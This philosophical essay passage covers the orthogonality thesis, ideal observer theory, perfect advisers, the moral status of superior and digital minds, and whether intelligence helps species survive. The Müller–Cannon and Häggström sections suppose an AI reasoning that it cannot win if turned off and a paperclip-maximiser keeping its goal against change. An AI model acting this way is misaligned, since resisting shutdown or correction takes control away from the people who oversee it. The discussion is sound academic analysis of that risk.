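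Bostrom allows a few exceptions. A very simple mind may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent mind that badly wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. The thesis concerns which minds are possible, so we can't infer from it which aims an intelligent mind is likely to have.

Bostrom adds that the thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong and believing that an act is right always gives us some motive to do it. A mind with a stronger desire for something else could still do wrong, and a highly intelligent mind might never form that belief.

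### Does intelligence include judging ends?

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean skill at predicting, planning and finding means to ends. He separates this from rationality, which some philosophers think also requires sensible ends. He borrows Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his future pains in the ordinary way unless they will happen on a Tuesday. This man would rather have agony next Tuesday than the mildest pain on Wednesday. Parfit considered the preference irrational. Bostrom needs only the weaker claim that such a man could be an excellent planner, who might, for instance, persuade his dentist to see him only on Tuesdays.

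Kant could have accepted the orthogonality thesis, which says that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. He wrote that a doctor's instructions for curing a man and a poisoner's instructions for killing him are equally valuable insofar as each achieves its purpose. Aristotle called skill at achieving a goal, good or bad, cleverness, and distinguished it from practical wisdom, which also requires good ends. Nearly everyone can accept the thesis if intelligence means cleverness, but if it means practical wisdom, a supremely intelligent mind with terrible aims is impossible by definition.

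Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think a well-known argument about AI shifts between these two senses. The first premise is that superintelligent machines are a realistic prospect and would be out of our control. The second is that any level of intelligence can go with any goals. The conclusion is that such machines could wipe us out. Müller and Cannon accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. The first needs general intelligence like ours, while the second is true only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to achieve goals that someone else has set.

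Müller and Cannon compare a foot soldier with the general of an army. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out orders. The general has to keep working out what the problem is, and may decide to lose a battle in order to win the war. Chess programs are like the soldier. They already play far better than any human, but they are harmless because they know nothing beyond the board. A program would become dangerous if it could look beyond the board and realise that it can't win once someone turns it off. But they argue that such a program should also be able to ask whether winning is worth the trouble. They think it would be arbitrary to suppose that a machine could have the thought "I cannot win at Go if I am turned off" but not the thought "Some things are more important than me winning at Go".

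In *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, Häggström (2021) replies that instrumental intelligence is enough for both premises. The machine can consider whether some things matter more than Go without accepting that they do, just as it can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese. If "matters more" means "leads to more wins at Go", which is the machine's only standard, then it is false that some things matter more than Go, and an intelligent machine will reject the claim.

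For the same reason, Häggström expects such a machine to keep its final goal. A machine that wants only paperclips might consider whether to care about ecosystems instead. It would still want only paperclips while deciding, so it would choose whichever goal led to more of them, usually the one it already had. But there are exceptions. For example, a more powerful machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip in sight unless the first machine adopted ecosystems as its goal, and promise to maintain 10¹⁷ paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

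Müller and Cannon point out that humans revise their goals after reflection. But a gambler who stops gambling for his children's sake is judging one of his goals by another. People have many goals that can conflict, so the human example doesn't show what a mind with a single final goal would do.

Häggström admits that his reply is partly circular, because it assumes that a machine can only judge goals by the goal it already has. That assumption would be false if there were objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent mind could discover them, and knowing them were enough to make it act on them. He calls this combination a tall order, because philosophers dispute every part of it. If we gave each claim an even chance of being true, given the ones before it, the chance of all three would be one in eight.

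The objection that the argument changes its subject therefore seems to fail. The ability to model the world and make plans would be enough to make a machine hard to control, and that ability can serve very different goals. But Müller and Cannon are right that the label "superintelligent" can mislead. Bostrom's usual definition requires a superintelligence to greatly exceed us in virtually every domain of interest, and judging which goals are good seems to be such a domain. If there are truths about which goals are good, a brilliant planner that can't recognize them isn't superintelligent by this definition, though it may be no less dangerous.

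A perfect mind could not have that blind spot. If there are truths about which ends are good, it knows them, and Hume's question is whether that knowledge would motivate it to pursue those ends. If there are no such truths, a flawless intellect could have almost any aims, and we would have to include goodness as a separate part of the definition of a perfect mind.

### The perfect mind as a standard of right and wrong

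Instead of asking whether a perfect mind would approve of what is right, some philosophers define "right" as what such a mind would approve of. Roderick Firth gave the best-known version in 1952. An act is right, on this view, if any ideal observer would react to it with approval. Firth's ideal observer has these traits:

- It knows all the non-moral facts.
- It is omnipercipient, which means that it can vividly imagine everything that anyone would experience.
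- It is disinterested, so it has no stake in any particular person or thing.
- It is dispassionate, so it feels no emotions.
- It is consistent.
- In other respects it is a normal human being.

The first trait leaves out moral facts because the definition would otherwise be circular. The observer would have to know what is right before its approval could make anything right. The theory requires only that there is a fact about how such an observer would react, not that one exists. Ben-Moshe's *A Defense of Modest Ideal Observer Theory* quotes Firth's remark that any plausible description of an ideal observer will be "a partial description of God".

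If no mind could know every truth, as Grim argued, Firth's observer is impossible. A defender could propose an observer who knows only the relevant facts. But deciding which facts are relevant to whether a lie is wrong seems to require a moral judgment.

It is also unclear why an observer with no interests or emotions would approve or disapprove of anything. The obvious remedy, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, is to make the observer compassionate and wise as well. But if "wise" means "good at moral judgement", the theory is circular again, because it defines right acts by the judgements of an observer who is itself defined as judging rightly.

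If Hume is right that knowledge and logic don't determine what a mind cares about, two ideal observers could agree on every fact and still react differently. Suppose one approves of breaking a promise to spare someone's feelings and the other doesn't. Firth's definition requires every ideal observer to approve of a right act and to disapprove of a wrong one, so breaking the promise would be neither. The philosopher Thomas Carson accepts that morality may be objective only on issues where all ideal observers would agree.

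Critics also ask how we could ever know what an omniscient being would think. Kawall's *On the Moral Epistemology of Ideal Observer Theories* (2006) answers that we can predict a bat's behaviour without having echolocation ourselves. An ideal observer's opinion of a white lie might depend on the weather on a planet of Alpha Centauri, but we have no reason to think it does. Kawall suggests looking to people like Dorothy Day, who opened a house for homeless people in New York during the Great Depression. She was well informed about poverty and had a good character, so an ideal observer would probably approve of the projects she thought worthwhile. This seems right for many ordinary cases. But we use our own moral judgement to decide whose character is good, so a society with bad values might choose the wrong people to imitate.

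Ben-Moshe prefers an observer without superhuman powers, and finds one in Adam Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759). Smith thought that we first learn to judge ourselves by noticing how other people react to us. We then realise that some of them are biased or don't know the facts, so we imagine how a fair and well-informed bystander would see us instead. In a slave-owning society, this bystander might consider only the interests of slave owners. Ben-Moshe argues that we can correct this too, by imagining a bystander who considers everyone an act affects. Such a bystander is much easier to consult than Firth's observer. This bystander is a good judge because of its fairness and sympathy, which suggests that Firth's observer also gets little of its moral authority from its immense intellect.

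### Could a perfect adviser know what is good for me?

A perfect mind might also serve as a standard for what makes a person's life go well. Peter Railton described a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill and longs for milk, without realising that he is dehydrated and that milk will make him worse. If Lonnie knew everything about his condition, he would want his actual self to drink clear fluids. Railton proposed that what is good for someone is what a fully informed version of that person would want him to want in his actual situation. Because the advice is meant for the actual Lonnie, a fully informed Lonnie could recommend a guidebook that he wouldn't need himself.

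An adviser who compares whole lives has to know what each would be like. *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (Sobel, 1994) argues that no single viewpoint can contain all this knowledge. Suppose the adviser lives each possible life in turn and remembers them all. One might be the life of an Amish farmer who has never known any other way to live. An adviser who remembered a career on the stage and twenty years at sea could not experience the farm as the farmer does, because the farmer's experience depends partly on not having known the alternatives.

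The adviser could instead forget each life before starting the next, and recover all the memories at the end. But she would then have to judge the farmer's contentment from a viewpoint the farmer never had, and her verdict might depend on the shock of remembering so many lives at once. Sobel also worried that a perfected adviser might regard our ordinary lives as we would regard life after severe brain damage. She might conclude that we would be better off dead, but this would not show that she was right.

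Connie Rosati raised a related objection in 1995. How a life feels depends on the personality of the person living it. A shy person might find a year of parties an ordeal, while an outgoing person might love it. An adviser who could appreciate both experiences would need a personality unlike either of theirs, and she might have so little in common with me that I would have no reason to defer to her preferences.

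One reply is that the adviser doesn't need to know everything. A student choosing between law and medicine can talk to lawyers and doctors, and an adviser who knew much more than those lawyers and doctors would give better advice even if she could not experience every career. Such an adviser is useful, but she no longer defines what is good for the student, because someone better informed might disagree with her.

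Another reply is to consult a separate adviser for each life and combine their opinions. With three possible lives, this could lead to a cycle like the one Condorcet described for voters. A mind that could split and merge, like the one Shanahan imagined, could send one half to the farm and the other to sea. But after merging it would remember both lives, so Sobel's objection would apply again.

The most promising reply is to accept that some lives have no definite ranking. If some fully informed versions of me would recommend the farm and others the sea, perhaps neither life would be better for me. Chang would say that the two lives might be on a par. This saves the theory from contradiction, but even a perfect adviser might then be unable to help with the hardest choices.

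### Does a greater mind count for more?

Jefferson denied that talent is a measure of a person's rights. But most people think that a human matters more than a mouse, and they often cite our mental abilities as the reason. If those abilities raise our moral status (how much our interests and lives count), a being whose abilities exceeded ours as far as ours exceed a mouse's might have a higher status still.

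We have no scale for measuring how far we exceed mice, but we can describe the difference roughly. A mouse can feel pain and fear, but it can't plan for next year or explain its actions. Suppose a visitor arrives who can feel pain as we do and also has mental capacities that we lack as completely as the mouse lacks these.

Peter Singer argues for equal consideration of equal interests, so if a mouse and a human suffer the same pain for the same length of time, the two pains are equally bad. We can still treat mice and people differently. A slap that a horse hardly notices would hurt a baby a great deal, so it is worse to slap the baby. Singer also thinks that killing a being who has plans for the future is usually worse than killing one who doesn't. In *Animal Liberation* (1975) he quotes Jefferson's letter and an 1851 speech by Sojourner Truth, who had escaped from slavery. Truth asked why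 she couldn't have her little pint full, if a woman's mind holds only a pint and a man's holds a quart.

On Singer's view, the visitor's headache counts exactly as much as an equally painful headache of ours. The visitor's death might be a greater loss than one of ours if the visitor had much more to look forward to, just as a person's death can be a greater loss than a mouse's.

Shelly Kagan disagrees with Singer in *How to Count Animals, More or Less* (2019). He argues that beings with more developed mental capacities have a higher status, and that the same harm matters more when it happens to a being with higher status. If a person's pains had a weight of 1 and a mouse's had a weight of 0.01, a mouse's agony measuring 50 would count for 0.5, less than a person's headache measuring 1. These numbers are invented, and Kagan could choose a higher weight for mice.

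If the visitor's pains have a weight of 100, its headache counts for 100, as much as the agony of two people at 50 each. Kagan accepts that beings with a higher status than ours could exist. Many people find this hard to believe, but our reluctance is weak evidence against him, because mice might also find it hard to believe that our status is higher than theirs.

Kagan's view is more troubling when applied to differences among people. If status rises with mental capacity, a more capable person might count for slightly more than a less capable one, which Jefferson denied. Kagan suggests that in practice we should recognise only a few broad levels of status, with people sharing a level. This is sensible, but a practical reason to treat people as equals doesn't show that they are equal.

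Allen Buchanan defends a threshold view, on which equality is more than a convenience. In a 2009 article about human enhancement, he argued that anyone who can respond to reasons and answer for their actions is a person, and that all persons have the same status. Similarly, everyone who passes an exam may get the same certificate, whether they scored 60 or 95. The visitor is certainly a person, but so are we, so its status is no higher than ours. Buchanan worried more about rights than about status. If a few people became vastly more capable, they might organise work and politics in ways that others could not follow, and then deny them some legal rights, much as we don't let young children vote.

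Jeff McMahan has asked why a single threshold should matter so much. If greater capacities make a large difference to status at one point, it is strange that they make none anywhere else. Some people with severe cognitive disabilities fall below Buchanan's threshold, so a defender of human equality must either accept that they count for less than everyone else or find another reason why they count equally, such as their relationships with other people.

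The visitor raises the possibility of a second threshold above ours. Buchanan doubted that there is one, partly because nobody has given a convincing description of what would lie beyond it. This is weak evidence, because we might be unable to describe it even if it existed, just as a mouse couldn't describe moral responsibility. In 2013 Thomas Douglas argued that Buchanan's response fails both on whether enhanced beings could have a higher status than persons and on whether their existence could harm the rest of us. For example, it might become permissible to sacrifice one of us to save several of them, as many people now think it permissible to kill mice to develop medicines. But Douglas pointed out that the higher beings would be better protected, so the overall distribution of protection against harm need not be worse.

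Each view has a drawback. Buchanan keeps us equal to the visitor but has to explain why the only important threshold happens to lie below us. Kagan ranks the visitor above us for the same reason he ranks us above mice, which is consistent but makes human equality less secure. Singer avoids both problems by giving up the idea that our own pains count for more than a mouse's. None of them makes intelligence alone the measure of status, because the capacities they appeal to, such as suffering, caring about the future or answering for one's actions, are not the same as skill at solving problems.

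### Higher status and more at stake

A being can have a stronger claim to our help without having a higher moral status. Doctors treat a broken leg before a bruise because the first patient has more at stake, though both patients matter equally. Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom applied this distinction to artificial minds in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021). In their terms, a super-patient has a higher moral status than ours, while a super-beneficiary gets much more well-being than we do from the same resources. Robert Nozick had imagined an extreme super-beneficiary in 1974, a "utility monster" that gains so much from everything it consumes that maximising total happiness would mean sacrificing everyone else to it.

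Digital minds could become super-beneficiaries by being cheap to run, easy to please, capable of more intense pleasures than ours, or simply fast. A digital mind that ran 1,000 times faster than ours could experience nearly six weeks of pain in an hour. The table shows how much this speed would matter if the visitor were such a mind, assuming that Kagan gave its pains a weight of 100.

| View | The visitor's pain equals a human's | The visitor's pain is 1,000 times as great |
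|---|---|---|
| Singer | It counts equally | It counts 1,000 times as much |
| Kagan | It counts 100 times as much | It counts 100,000 times as much |
| Buchanan | The two have equal status | The two still have equal status, but the visitor's need is greater |

Someone who rejects any ranking of status may therefore still have to give the visitor most of the medicine. Equal status alone doesn't settle how to share scarce resources. A utilitarian would send them wherever they add the most to total well-being, while someone who cares about fair shares could refuse to let one being take them all, however much it would enjoy them.

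Shulman and Bostrom suggest a compromise in which super-beneficiaries receive 99.99% of all resources and humans receive 0.01%. A utilitarian would consider this nearly as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. If digital minds made the economy a million times larger, the humans' share would be 100 times what they have now. Häggström recalls a similar proposal from Bostrom's earlier book, which would devote nearly the whole accessible universe to producing pleasure but reserve the Milky Way for humans. These compromises might satisfy people who disagree about ethics, but they depend on the growth happening and on the stronger party keeping the agreement.

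Intelligence doesn't automatically make a mind a super-beneficiary. In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?* (2026), Klotz distinguishes general intelligence from consciousness and notes that many philosophers regard consciousness as sufficient for moral status. If a brilliant machine felt nothing, Singer would say it had no interests for us to consider, while Kagan allows that its ability to act on its own preferences might still give it some status. We might also owe a machine more because we created it. Klotz cites Eric Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza's suggestion that people who create such minds would have duties to them like those of parents to children. That would be as much a reason to care for a dull machine as for a brilliant one.

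### Is intelligence good for those who have it?

Klotz mainly asks whether general intelligence helps a species survive. Our species has existed for about 300,000 years, while horseshoe crabs have lasted more than 450 million years and cyanobacteria billions of years. When an asteroid struck 66 million years ago, small animals that burrowed and could eat many kinds of food survived, and there is no sign that cleverness helped.

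Intelligence may help individuals survive but endanger their species. Klotz cites evidence that birds with relatively large brains have lower death rates, and that mammals with larger brains face a higher risk of extinction because they have longer pregnancies and smaller litters. He adds that general intelligence seems to be the only survival strategy that lets a species destroy itself, for example with nuclear weapons or engineered diseases. He concludes that the long-term value of intelligence is an open question, and that even an artificial intelligence with good aims might inherit the danger.

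The comparison with horseshoe crabs is weak evidence about whether intelligence helps a species survive. Horseshoe crabs are a group of many species, most of them extinct, whereas humans are one species, and a typical mammal species lasts only about a million years. Klotz also acknowledges survivorship bias, since we notice the surviving ancient lineages and not the many that died out. Even if intelligence had no effect on survival, the longest-lasting of millions of unintelligent lineages would probably be older than the only generally intelligent species. The mass extinctions are no better as a test, because no generally intelligent species was alive during them.

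Klotz's claim that only intelligent species endanger themselves is doubtful too. Some geologists think the oxygen released by the cyanobacteria he mentions helped cover much of the Earth in ice over two billion years ago. The cyanobacteria survived, but they could not notice what they were doing or stop.

Klotz thinks the most compelling objection is that intelligence can prevent extinction, whereas a horseshoe crab, for example, can't deflect an asteroid. He replies that no intelligent species has yet shown that it can save itself, and that ours has created new dangers faster than it has learned to control them. The first reply is a little out of date, because in 2022 NASA crashed a spacecraft into a small asteroid and measurably changed its orbit. The second is stronger. In 2020 the philosopher Toby Ord estimated the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at about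 one in six, with natural causes contributing only about one in 10,000. These are one person's estimates, but if they are roughly right, we have added far more risk than we could remove by deflecting asteroids.

The objection becomes much stronger over the very long periods that Klotz thinks we should consider. In about a billion years, the brightening Sun will probably make the Earth too hot for complex life. Horseshoe crabs, however sturdy, can't do anything about that. An intelligent species might move to another planet or shade its own, if it survived its own inventions long enough. So intelligence may well be a dangerous strategy for the next few centuries but the only one with any chance of ensuring survival in the long run.

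Intelligence is also valuable for reasons other than survival, as Klotz accepts. It lets us understand the world, make music and wonder how to live. John Stuart Mill wrote in 1861 that it is better to be Socrates dissatisfied than a fool satisfied. He argued that if the fool disagrees, it is because he knows only his own side of the question, while Socrates knows both. But Sobel's objection to the perfect adviser applies here too, because Socrates has never experienced life with a fool's mind, even if he has enjoyed some of the same jokes and dinners.
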